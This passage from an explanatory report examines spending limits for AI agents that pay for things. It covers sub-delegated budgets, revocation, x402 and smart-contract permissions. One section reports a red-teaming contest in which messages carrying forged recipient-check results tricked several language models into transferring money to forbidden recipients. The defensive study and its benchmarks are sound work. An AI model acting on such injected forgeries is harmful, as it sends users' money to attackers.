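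*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency, keeps the running totals in the same isolated program as the signing keys and the rules. The agent can't alter this program. The program reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself instead of relying on what the agent reports. It then runs eight checks, including a ceiling per payment and limits per day, week and month, and signs only if the payment passes. If no rule allows the payment, the request goes to a person.

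As Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*, a ledger can still fail to enforce a limit if two concurrent requests read the same balance. If an agent has $100 left and makes two $60 requests at once, the ledger may check each against the full $100 and approve both, so the agent spends $120. Their company, ChainIT, avoids this by reserving the money before it issues a single-use credential for the payment, so the second request would be checked against the remaining $40.

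Wang's program likewise checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step, with no other request in between. It releases the reservation only if signing fails. An agent that has a signed payment could send it to the blockchain at any time, so the money has to count as spent.

Another weakness is that Wang's program keeps a separate total for each asset and doesn't convert between currencies. Limits of $100 a day on each of two stablecoins therefore allow $200 a day in total. Even the same stablecoin on two blockchains counts as two assets.

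A ledger also omits any payment that doesn't pass through it. Wang states that an agent with direct access to the signing functions can bypass the limits. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) simulated a payment service twice and added a payment that bypassed it in one run. The service's records were identical in both runs, although total spending was 200 cents without the extra payment and 300 cents with it. An auditor who sees only the ledger can't detect the difference, so the principal has to make sure that no other card, key or account can be used to pay for the same task.

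### Three sub-agents with $50 each

Agents can also pass part of their authority and budget to other agents, which is called sub-delegation. An agent planning a trip might give the flight to one sub-agent, the hotel to another and the restaurant bookings to a third. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves sub-delegation out of scope but suggests that mandates could support it.

Suppose an agent with $100 gives each of three sub-agents a $50 ceiling. The most they can spend depends on what happens to the parent's own $100:

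| How the ceilings work | What the third sub-agent gets | Most that all four agents can spend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied, with a check on each payment but no running total | $50 for each payment | No fixed total |
| Copied, with a separate running total for each agent | $50 | $250 |
| Subtracted from the parent's $100 | Nothing | $100 |
| Copied, but every payment also counts against the parent's $100 | Up to $50, if that much is left | $100 |

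The $250 is $50 for each sub-agent plus the $100 that the parent can still spend. Even if the parent spends nothing, the sub-agents can spend $150 in total, which is more than the user allowed.

AIP's tokens permit this kind of copying. Each agent in a chain can lower the budget it received but can't raise it. In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinating agent with $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary helper $0.10. In 100 tests, the software rejected every attempt to widen an agent's authority, including attempts to increase its budget. But three $50 tokens from a parent with $100 would all pass, even though they total $150, because none of them exceeds the parent's budget.

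Copying a spending ceiling to several sub-agents allows more overspending as delegation chains grow. AIP allows three levels of delegation by default. If every agent gives $50 ceilings to three others, there are 3 sub-agents at the first level, 9 at the second and 27 at the third. Even if each of these 39 agents can spend only $50 in total, together they could spend $1,950, far more than the original agent's $100 budget.

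Subtracting each delegated amount from the parent's budget prevents this. If the parent has P dollars left and delegates x, the child gets x and the parent keeps P − x. The total stays at P however many times agents delegate. The amount x must be at least zero and no more than P. In the example, the parent has nothing left after it funds two sub-agents, so it can't fund the third.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library for running agents that tracks dollars, tool calls and tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. If the parent's budget for a resource is limited, the child's must be too.

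Version 0.0.3 of the library didn't fully enforce the rule, because it accepted negative amounts. A parent with $100 that handed over −$50 would have ended up with $150. The child would owe $50 on paper, keeping the sum at $100, but nobody would collect the debt. The same version also let agents keep running after their dollar budgets had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in version 0.0.4. The library still has no model prices, so the developer's application has to report each dollar charge. If the application fails to report one, the charge isn't deducted from the agent's budget, and the agent can spend that money again.

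Wang subtracts a sub-agent's limits from the parent's remaining budget and also counts each of the sub-agent's payments against that budget. Presumably the payments use up the money already set aside, because otherwise a sub-agent that was given $50 and spent it would reduce the parent's budget by $100. Together, an agent and all of its sub-agents can't spend more than the agent at the top was allowed. Wang also requires the human principal to sign a certificate for every new sub-agent. That makes uncontrolled copying unlikely, but an agent working overnight would have to wait for its principal before it could recruit help. Prakash's agents, by contrast, can create temporary helpers by themselves.

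Subtraction can leave money idle with a sub-agent that doesn't need it, and a shared count can leave the last sub-agent with nothing. Either problem can keep agents from finishing their tasks, but both methods are much better than copying for a principal who mainly worries about overspending.

### Proofs about one chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves that authority can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents. The budgets in the paper limit things such as the number of irreversible actions, the amount of computing and "blast radius", a score for how much damage an agent could do, rather than money. These limits can only fall from one agent to the next, and each sub-agent inherits a record of what its parent has already used, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by delegating its work.

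The proof compares each agent with the one above it, but it doesn't add up the units used by sub-agents with the same parent. Suppose a parent with a limit of 100 units has used 20 and delegates to three sub-agents, each with the same limit and the same record of 20 units used. Each has 80 left, which is no more than the parent had, so the theorem holds for all three chains. If each sub-agent then keeps its own count, the total could reach 20 + 3 × 80 = 260 units. To prevent this, the software would have to record their use in a shared total.

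Muruaga's tests show that counting transfers within a session can work. In one test, the software blocked a third transfer by an agent limited to two. An attack split across two sessions succeeded because the software keeps a separate action history for each session. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a proxy of the same name, a program between agents and their tools that checks each action against a signed mandate. A mandate can set a quota, such as a total amount of payments while it is valid, and the proxy tracks use against that quota. A sub-agent's mandate can only be narrower than its parent's. But if a parent with a $100 quota passes on a $100 quota, the paper does not settle whether the two agents share $100 or have $200 between them. Racioppi lists the relationship between quotas and delegation among six unresolved design questions.

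### Stopping a chain of agents

Revocation also has to reach sub-agents. Suppose a user revokes a coordinating agent's authority after it has delegated a $50 budget to a hotel agent. The hotel agent's own credential may still look valid, so whoever checks it also has to check whether the coordinator's credential has been revoked.

Racioppi's proxy verifies the whole chain of mandates for each action, so revoking a mandate near the top should stop every agent below it. The principal signs the revocation and sends it to each place that enforces the mandate. If one of those places hasn't received a recent update, it refuses the agent's actions. This limits how long a thief can keep spending by blocking a revocation, but it also means a network fault can stop a legitimate agent.

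Blackburn and colleagues match the check on an agent's status to the risk of the payment. A recent stored copy of the status may be enough for a low-risk payment, while a high-risk payment may need a live check. Using the stored copy saves time, but an agent can still make low-risk payments for a short period after the principal has withdrawn its authority.

Prakash mostly relies on expiry. AIP's tokens should last less than an hour, and a list of revoked keys is optional. A sub-agent with a 50-minute token could therefore keep working for most of an hour after the user stopped the coordinator. AP2 also recommends the shortest practical lifetime for an open mandate, and its samples last one hour. A short lifetime isn't always possible, since a mandate to buy the concert tickets may have to last for weeks. For such long-lived mandates, AP2 advises developers to let users see and manage those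 still active.

In Wang's protocol, the principal can freeze an agent, which stops the signing program from signing anything more for it. Wang describes the freeze as covering that agent, so a principal should probably freeze the agent's sub-agents too. The freeze doesn't recall payments the program has already signed or money the agent has placed in escrow. The principal has to cancel those on the blockchain, if that is still possible.

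### Why $300 stays reserved

Payments in progress also affect how much of the budget is left. Nandi and colleagues describe a travel business whose hotel agent requests a $200 payment. The business's payment service sends the request to the provider but gets no reply, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the provider, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Pausing the agent or revoking its key doesn't show which of these happened.

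Their software, TrustBound, handles this by distinguishing an allowance that an agent has claimed from one that nobody has used. For a $500 trip, a coordinating program might set aside $300 for the hotel, and it has to claim this allowance before any work on the hotel starts. If the business later retires the allowance, no one can start new payments under it, but the $300 stays reserved.

With the $300 still reserved, the replacement agent can spend only $200, so the total can't exceed $500. If TrustBound released the $300 instead, the replacement agent could spend the full $500, and a delayed $300 hotel payment could then bring the trip's total to $800. If nobody had claimed the allowance, no payment could be on its way, so TrustBound would release the full $300.

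The drawback is that if the hotel payment failed, $300 stays reserved and the business's agents can't use it. TrustBound doesn't yet return the money automatically, so someone has to ask the provider what happened. In 40 simulated cases, programs that only repeated their request or read the service's stored records never determined the outcome. Checking with the provider settled 30 of the cases, and the other 10 stayed open because the provider hadn't finished. None of the programs caused a second charge, however many requests they sent.

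Nandi and colleagues also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove when a business can safely close its books. The service must record every payment before allowing it, and then stop accepting new payments. Once each recorded payment has either gone through or become impossible, no more money can leave. If the provider reports the outcomes truthfully, the business also knows exactly which payments happened. The proof covers individual payments rather than sums of money, so it doesn't include the $300 rule.

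Even checking a payment's status with the provider can cause errors. In an early version of the software, one process read that a payment was pending, then paused while another process recorded that the payment had finished. When the first process tried to apply its older information, the service treated the two reports as contradictory and could never close the account. The researchers fixed this by making the service detect outdated information, or lock its records while it asks the provider.

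### What developers can use

AP2 is a published specification with a software kit and sample code for card and x402 payments. Most of the other designs are research prototypes, and their tests often concern something other than budgets:

| Design | What exists | What the tests cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIP | Open-source software in Python and Rust | 600 attacks, none of which reused a valid token to overspend |
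| AESP | Open-source software kit | 208 software tests; trials of security and speed are planned |
| Concordat | Published Python library | Whether airline service agents get a customer's consent |
| Bounded Agents | Open-source reference version | 99 delegation scenarios and public security benchmarks |
| TrustBound | Open-source prototype | A simulated payment provider |
| Mandato | System under construction | Trials are planned |
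| Provable Authority | ChainIT's description of its own protocol | Worked examples of payments |

An earlier version of TrustBound also processed 200 test cents in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. Ke Jiang and colleagues formally analysed AP2 and other agent payment protocols, but according to Nandi and colleagues, that analysis dealt with individual transactions. It therefore doesn't establish that a budget holds across many payments.

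Today, a developer who needs a firm limit on the combined spending of several agents would do better to have a card issuer track the total. With Stripe, a business could give each of three sub-agents its own card with a $50 limit and set a $100 cardholder limit across all three. If the agents have no other way to pay, this gives the same result as the last row of the table on sub-delegation.

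## How do stablecoin wallets and pay-per-request systems limit agents?

A card issuer can enforce a firm combined spending limit across several agents, but card fees are too high for purchases of a few cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu et al., 2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a five-cent purchase, the fee would be about six times the price. Agents have reason to make many purchases this small, such as one search, one news article or one answer from another company's language model.

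The x402 protocol lets software pay in stablecoins as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, developed it and in April 2026 handed it over to the x402 Foundation, whose founding members include Google, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Amazon Web Services, The Defiant reported.

### A five-cent payment

Suppose a research agent wants a company's latest accounts from a data service that charges five cents. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the steps:

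1. The agent's software asks the service's server for the accounts.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The reply states the price, the stablecoin, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for five cents.
4. The software repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the authorisation, usually through a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for the seller.
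6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. This is settlement, when the five cents move from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
7. The server delivers the accounts with a reference to the payment.

Settlement takes about a second. Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month, and it pays the blockchain's fee. Cloudflare's *x402* explains that the facilitator never holds the money. The signature covers the amount, the recipient, the blockchain and an expiry time, so neither the seller nor the facilitator can raise the amount.

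For prices that depend on how much work the server does, x402 has a scheme named "upto", in which the agent signs a maximum and the seller charges the actual cost. An agent might authorise up to 40 cents for a language model's answer and pay only 12. Until the final charge is known, a budget should count the full 40 cents, because the seller could take that much.

### Why the limit has to come before the signature

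An x402 buyer can't dispute a charge the way a cardholder can through a bank. Coinbase describes payments under both the fixed-price and "upto" schemes as irreversible once settled, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment. Coinbase also runs the Bazaar, a catalogue of paid services that have settled a payment. A listing there doesn't guarantee what the service delivers, so an agent could pay for useless data.

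The seller needs only the wallet's signature to collect payment, so a spending limit has to be applied before step 3. If the blockchain is slow to confirm a payment, the server may report it as pending. Sending the same authorisation again is safe, but signing a new one can charge the buyer twice. The limit therefore has to count payments whose outcome is still unclear, or it would let the second charge through.

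Sellers can lose money too. Jin and colleagues reviewed problem reports from developers of blockchain agents and found nine about payment settlement. In some, the software did the work without collecting the money.

### A budget for one session

A provider can set the limit on its own server, between the agent and the wallet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this in AgentCore payments, part of its Amazon Bedrock AgentCore service for running agents. A developer opens a "payment session" for one piece of work and gives it a maximum spend and an expiry time.

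Suppose the session has a budget of $2 and lasts an hour. After 40 minutes the agent has spent $1.90 and tries to make a 15-cent purchase. AWS checks the request before the wallet signs anything, finds that the total would be $2.05, and refuses. The agent could still make a 10-cent purchase before the hour is up.

AWS also separates the permission to set budgets from the permission to pay. According to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, the role that configures sessions can't make payments, and no single role can both raise a budget and spend from it. A developer who gave the agent's program both roles would remove this protection.

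The money stays in the user's own wallet, provided by either Coinbase or Privy, a wallet company owned by Stripe. The user adds money on the provider's website, which the agent can't reach, and then separately gives the agent permission to spend. The user can later revoke that permission or withdraw the money.

A session budget covers only one session, though, and the developer sets it rather than the user. If the developer's software opens 50 sessions of $2 in a day, the agent can spend $100 without exceeding any session's limit. To limit spending across sessions, the user has to set a limit in the wallet or load only a small amount. Developers can also set alarms for unusually fast spending, which might catch a run of sessions like this.

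Budgets may also need to be much larger than $2. Travala, a travel company, uses AgentCore payments for hotel bookings, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*.

### Limits in Coinbase's wallet and in the agent's own program

Coinbase's Agentic Wallet lets the user cap spending per call and per session. With Coinbase's example limits of 5 cents per call and $5 per session, an agent could make 100 purchases at the highest price in one session. The agent can't change the limits or add funds. It can pay x402 services but can't send money to an address of its choice. This restriction gives limited protection, because anyone can set up an x402 service.

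Users sign in to this wallet with an emailed code. A user who sets transfer limits on Circle's agent wallets has to choose one per payment, per day, per week and per month, and Circle also emails a code to confirm changes to the limits. An agent that can read the inbox might be able to approve its own increase. Principals can avoid this risk by using an email address that the agent can't open.

Developers can also set limits in their own programs with Coinbase's x402 software for buyers. One Coinbase code sample allows up to 1 cent per payment and 5 cents in any 24 hours. The software reserves the money before it pays and keeps it reserved if the payment's outcome is unclear, much as TrustBound does with the $300 for a hotel.

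The limit per payment is easy to get wrong. Coinbase warns that a limit tied to one stablecoin doesn't apply to payments in any other. If the developer doesn't name a stablecoin, the software compares raw units, which are worth different amounts in different tokens. For example, 10,000 units of USDC are worth one cent, but 10,000 units of a token with two decimal places are 100 whole tokens.

Limits in the agent's own program are also easier to bypass than limits on AWS's servers, since whoever controls the program may be able to change them. Even without an attacker, ten copies of the program that each apply their own 5-cent limit could spend 50 cents. Developer guidance from Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, therefore recommends keeping one persistent spending total across all processes.

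### Limits in a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a smart contract that lets a user allow an agent's account to draw money from the user's account, up to a limit such as 10 USDC a week. When the agent asks for money, the contract adds the amount requested to what the agent has already drawn that week. If the total is over 10 USDC, the transaction fails.

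Keeping the running total on the blockchain solves two of the problems with signed mandates. It's clear who keeps the total, and two simultaneous requests can't both use the last $3, because the blockchain processes them one after the other. The rule also doesn't depend on Coinbase's servers to check each payment.

However, the contract tracks less of an agent's spending than a provider's server does, because each permission covers only one token on one blockchain. A user can also grant the same agent two identical permissions, perhaps by mistake, which would let it draw 20 USDC a week instead of 10.

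Another weakness is that the contract sends the money to the agent's account rather than to a seller, so it limits how much the agent draws but not what it later pays or to whom. An agent that draws 10 USDC a week for four weeks and spends nothing will hold 40 USDC, and revoking the permission doesn't bring that money back. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent draw money only when it is about to pay.

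The Delegation Framework from MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, is more flexible. The user signs a delegation with conditions such as a total budget, a period limit, an expiry date or a list of permitted recipients. Small contracts check these conditions each time the agent uses the delegation, and if any check fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction.

MetaMask's framework also lets an agent delegate its authority to sub-agents with tighter conditions, but the user's original conditions still apply to every payment. If the user set a total spending limit of $100, three sub-agents with $50 each can't spend more than $100 between them. Revoking the original delegation stops all of them. The user still has to choose the right conditions, because a delegation with an expiry date but no total limit could let the agent empty the account before that date.

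A simpler option is a token allowance, in which the token's contract records the most that another account may move. This works as a total budget, but it doesn't renew each week or restrict what the agent buys. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers allowances among other methods in its survey of blockchain payments between agents.

### Money loaded in advance

The simplest limit is the amount in the wallet. An agent with $20 can't pay $21, because the blockchain will reject the transfer. The principal doesn't need any special software to set this limit. If the principal also controls the wallet, they can stop the agent by moving the money out.

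A small balance limits the total loss but not the price of any one purchase. Fireblocks warns that checking the balance before a payment is not a spending limit, since a funded wallet pays whatever the seller quotes unless another rule stops it. A seller could charge the agent $20 for data worth five cents. Automatic refills remove the limit on total loss, as they do with a balance cap.

Combining these limits makes sense. Suppose a user keeps $20 in an account, lets the agent draw $10 a week through a smart contract, and uses a service that limits each session to $2 and each call to 5 cents. The per-call limit stops a seller from charging $1 for data worth 5 cents. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, it loses at most $2 in that session. A thief who stole the agent's key could bypass the service's limits, but the contract would still allow only $10 a week, which gives the user time to revoke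 the permission.

The main systems differ in who has to act when the principal wants to stop the agent:

| System | What it limits | Who enforces it | How the principal stops the agent | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCore payments | Total and duration of a session | AWS | Revokes the agent's permission with the wallet provider | Generally available since August 2026 |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Each call and each session | Coinbase's wallet service | Lowers the limits or moves the money out | Available |
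| Coinbase Spend Permissions | Amount drawn per period | A smart contract | Revokes the permission on the blockchain | Live on six blockchains, including Base and Ethereum |
| MetaMask Delegation Framework | Whatever conditions the user signs | Smart contracts | Disables the delegation on the blockchain | Live on Ethereum and other blockchains |
| Cloudflare Wallets | Single payments and permitted merchants | Cloudflare | No live budget to revoke at launch | Announced in August 2026; users could only claim a handle |
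| Prefunded wallet | The balance | The blockchain | Moves the money out | Works with any wallet |

AWS opened AgentCore payments to all customers on 18 August, after a preview that began in May, according to *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (AWS, 2026). Cloudflare's wallets were at a much earlier stage that month. *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (InfoQ, 2026) reported that people were already complaining about others squatting on the handles that identify wallets, and that the planned controls apply to single payments rather than sequences of payments.

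Revocation on a blockchain isn't instant either, because it is itself a transaction. A payment that the blockchain processes first will still go through.

### A thousand payments from one deposit

Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per payment once a service has used up its free payments, so a service that charges the same amount per call would then earn nothing. To reduce such fees, several newer systems let an agent approve one sum, make many small payments against it, and settle them together.

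The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo introduced in March 2026, supports one-off charges and sessions. In a one-off charge, the money moves at once, as with x402. In a session, the agent first deposits money and then pays with vouchers, which are signed promises that the seller can cash in later.

Suppose an agent deposits $5 in a smart contract for a translation service that charges 0.2 cents per paragraph. With each paragraph, the agent signs a voucher for the total it owes so far, starting at 0.2 cents, then 0.4 cents, then 0.6 cents. The agent sends the vouchers directly to the service, so they incur no blockchain fees. After 1,000 paragraphs, the service submits only the latest voucher, the contract pays it $2, and the remaining $3 goes back to the agent. At Coinbase's price, settling each payment separately would have cost $1, half of the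 service's income.

The deposit also works as a total budget, because the contract can't pay out more than the $5 it holds. If the principal ends the session early, the service can still collect on the vouchers it already has, and the principal gets the rest of the deposit back. The main drawback is that each deposit is for one seller. An agent that deposits $5 for each of ten services ties up $50, even if it spends only a few dollars.

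The x402 protocol has a similar scheme, but Coinbase withdrew its server software for that scheme because the software could accept a buyer's payment without paying the seller.

Refunds under MPP are also up to the seller. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the protocol has no refund process of its own, so a seller refunding a one-off charge has to send the money back directly.

MPP also supports card payments. On the day MPP launched, Visa (2026) published a specification and software kit that let agents pay with a tokenised card credential in the same exchange. Visa announced no new spending limit for MPP, but it built both on Intelligent Commerce, so the maximum amount in a cardholder's instruction presumably still applies. Zhang and colleagues argue that card networks are poorly suited to frequent small payments because the network has to authorise each one separately. Cards are therefore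 probably more useful for an agent's larger purchases, where the buyer may also want the right to dispute a charge.

Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines combines vouchers with a budget that covers several sellers. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop asks an agent to build its website. The agent finds providers for photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and proposes a plan with an estimated cost. The owner approves a spending limit, which goes into a smart contract, and chooses a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility to fund it. The agent pays the providers with vouchers, and the providers later submit their sales in batches.

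A shared budget avoids ten separate deposits, but it needs a running total, as a reusable mandate does. Without one, two $150 vouchers to different providers could exceed a $200 limit by $100. Mastercard says it guarantees settlement, which protects the providers, but it doesn't explain how it keeps the running total or who would pay the extra $100. The service seems to be at an early stage, since Mastercard is still working with partners to validate its main uses and interested businesses have to contact a representative.

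### How much agents actually pay this way

The Defiant reported that Coinbase had counted more than 160 million x402 transactions since launch, with over 90% of the volume on Base. But blockchain records don't show who controls a wallet, so a company can create millions of payments by moving money between its own wallets.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these payments from real purchases. They counted USDC transfers on Base that used x402's type of signed authorisation and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, they found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

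They then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went afterwards. If one source had funded a group of wallets that all paid the same recipient, they treated the group as linked. This gave three categories:

| Type of payment | Share of settlements | Value | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
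| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| Unattributed: the money went outside any group they could identify | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 63 cents |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another 337 linked wallets made 31.6 million payments to one operator's address, and 98% of the money returned to the source that had funded the wallets. Such traffic costs its creators almost nothing when facilitators pay the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million settlements at about $356,000. Activity fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment in January 2026, although some of the busiest groups were also winding down that month.

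Real spending by independent buyers is therefore hard to measure. Ling and colleagues' lower limit is $187,861, the amount they could trace from apparently independent buyers to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue. Their upper limit is $20.3 million, which includes all the internal payments because a wallet company might be recording real customers' purchases that way.

Even payments to listed services don't prove that agents received anything, because the blockchain records the transfer but not whether the server then delivered what was paid for. When the researchers contacted the 910 web hosts in the catalogue that offered payment on Base, only 474 replied with a working request for payment.

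Jin and colleagues counted more recent payments on Base and found 11.6 million settlements in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or 5.5 cents on average. They describe the market as active, but they didn't filter out payments between linked wallets, so the real market may be much smaller.

If these small payments are typical, a limit of $1 per payment would rarely stop an agent, and the daily or monthly total matters more. The 16,892 buyers in Jin and colleagues' data spent an average of $38 each over the 30 days, well below Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month. A few wallets may have spent far more than the average, since Ling and colleagues found payments heavily concentrated among a small number of operators.

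## What do limits stop, and what passes beneath them?

A spending limit caps what an agent's owner can lose, whatever causes the loss. Suppose an agent with a total budget of $10 gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying the same five-cent report. The payments stop after 200 copies. A thief who takes the agent's credential can't spend more than $10 either. Cloudflare argues that caps give agents more freedom, because an owner can worry less about an agent responsible for $10 than about one responsible for $1,000. But the limit doesn't prevent the agent from buying 199 unnecessary copies, since each one costs five cents and fits the budget.

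### Runaway loops

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up unexpected costs, drawn from public problem reports on open-source software for building agents. The bills were mainly for running language models rather than for purchases from sellers. Often the agent failed at something, tried again, and paid for every attempt. One user reported losing about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Khan found no case in which developers had fixed the fault before at least one user paid for it. He chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

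A cap would have bounded all of these losses, even if nobody knew the cause in advance, but it has to count cost directly. Khan tested several kinds of limit on one retry loop, with a cap of about half a cent. Limits on the number of calls let some agents overshoot the cap roughly 14 times over, because calls vary in length. Software that added up the cost after each call let one call too many through. A program that reserved a cautious estimate of the cost before each call never exceeded the cap.

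Reserving works less well when the price isn't known beforehand. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting agents' resources, can fully enforce a budget across many calls because a monitor outside the agent can halt it between actions. But it can only approximate a cost ceiling, since the cost of a call is known only after it ends. Khan found a similar problem with reasoning models, whose providers also charge for hidden text that the usual cap on output length doesn't cover.

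Purchases are easier to limit because the seller normally states a price first. *APEX* (2026), a prototype for agents that pay for web services, adds each price to what the agent has already spent that day and refuses the payment if the total would exceed the daily budget. If c is the cost of each accepted request and B is the budget, the rule guarantees that

Σ c ≤ B.

Any set of purchases that adds up to B or less satisfies this, whether or not the principal wanted them.

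### Attacks on a payment agent, with and without a check

Principals also worry that an attacker will talk the agent into sending money to the wrong person. A list of permitted recipients addresses this directly, and *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested how well such a list works. Between March and August 2026, contestants competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to make an AI agent at a simulated bank transfer money to recipients outside its policy. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attempts on 14 language models under two conditions: one in which every transfer the model requested went through, and one in which ordinary software first checked each transfer against the policy.

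The main results come from three versions of the policy, which allowed between one and three recipients and payments of up to $500, $1,000 or $2,500:

| | Model alone | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

More than 25,000 runs still ended in a payment, so the check didn't reach zero failures by blocking everything. Many of the runs replay attempts from the same contestant's session, so they aren't independent. Allowing for that, Uchibeke calculates that the true failure rate could be as high as 0.38% per session.

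In 112 of the 140 failures, the model made the payment because a contestant's message contained a forged result from the bank's recipient check. Seven of the models accepted such forgeries as real. The forgeries did not affect the software, which compared the actual recipient with the list and ignored the conversation.

The experiment is good evidence for lists of recipients and much weaker evidence for limits on amounts. Of the 187 transfers that the check refused, 148 had a forbidden recipient and only 13 broke a spending limit. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but he has released the data and counted failures from the transfers themselves rather than relying on anyone's judgement, so others can recalculate the results.

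Many payments passed both the recipient list and the spending limits. Under one policy, the agent could make documented transfers to a single approved recipient. All 14 models made such a payment in response to 809 of the 1,293 attack messages for that policy. Uchibeke did not judge whether these payments were legitimate, and he warns that a payment can't be assumed legitimate because the policy permitted it. A recipient list restricts where money can go but doesn't check whether the person requesting the transfer has any right to it.

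### Valid payments that add up to misuse

In their survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang and colleagues describe the general weakness. Authorisation checks each payment individually, so a series of allowed payments can still break the boundary the principal intended. They identify repetition, splitting and timing as the ways this happens. The dozens of $99 purchases under a $100 ceiling were an example of repetition. Several agents can also together exceed a boundary that each one stays within.

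The survey also raises a problem of consent. A user who sets up a standing permission in January approves purchases that nobody has thought of yet. By June, the agent may be paying for things the user would refuse if asked, even though the permission still authorises every payment.

Period limits and total budgets cap cumulative spending, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that authorisation policies don't capture it. Their survey lists both among existing designs. But these limits only add up money, so a $1,000 budget for office supplies allows five orders for the same $200 printer just as it allows five orders for different $200 items.

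Telling these cases apart requires a rule that relates one payment to another. InfoQ's example is a rule that stops an agent from paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. Another rule would let the agent pay a vendor only after checking the vendor against an approved catalogue. InfoQ found neither kind of rule in the controls Cloudflare has announced.

An agent can also make a valid payment for poor work. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that puts money in escrow for a piece of work. A reviewer approves the work, and the escrow contract releases the money. If the reviewer approved poor work on little evidence, the principal has paid for it even though every component followed its rules. The paper points out that AP2, x402 and MPP authorise payments without establishing that the seller did the work.

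Each of these failures corresponds to a rule that was missing:

| Payment that fits the limit | Missing rule |
| --- | --- |
| A second charge for something the agent already has | Compare each request with earlier receipts |
| A price above the seller's own list | Compare the quote with the listed price |
| A retry after a payment that seemed to fail | Allow one payment per order, however many attempts |
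| Several small purchases in place of one large one | Keep a total for the whole task |
| Payment for work that is missing or poor | Require evidence of the result before releasing the money |
| A payment from a plan the principal has since changed | Check which plan is current |

### Twelve models with a client's money

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) measured how often agents with a budget make some of these mistakes. Each of 12 model configurations (a language model with particular settings) attempted 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, for a total of 1,872 runs. The agents bought data through x402, and the payments settled in real USDC on the Solana blockchain.

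In the payment tasks, the agent had to buy data from simulated sellers, calculate an answer and submit an expense report. Some sellers were dishonest. To pass, the agent had to get all three parts right without a payment error. The tasks fall into three groups:

| Main challenge | Runs passed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation and accounting | 276 of 324 | 85.2% |
| Buying data within a budget | 304 of 324 | 93.8% |
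| Dishonest sellers | 205 of 312 | 65.7% |

The agents were therefore good at staying within a budget and much worse at refusing charges the client didn't owe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows the gap most clearly, passing all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers.

The most effective trap was a request to pay again for data the agent had already bought, which worked in 52 of 108 encounters. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's listed price. These two traps accounted for 112 of the 141 incidents in which a seller cheated an agent.

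In one task, the client wanted a valuation of three companies and the profit on three bets, with a data budget of 2.4 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made 12 purchases at 0.1 cents apiece. One seller then asked both to pay again for a sheet of company figures. Opus refused, bought the sheet from another seller for 1 cent, and passed the task with a total of 2.2 cents. Sonnet paid the first seller another 0.1 cents and failed the task with a total of 1.3 cents, also within the budget.

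No budget could have stopped the failed run and allowed the successful one, because the failed run spent less. A 2-cent limit would have stopped Opus and let Sonnet's duplicate payment through. The grading is strict, since a client who cared only about the bill might prefer Sonnet's run, which cost 0.9 cents less. But an agent that pays again whenever a seller asks would lose far more on larger purchases. In all nine cases where a seller asked for a second payment, Sonnet paid and Opus refused.

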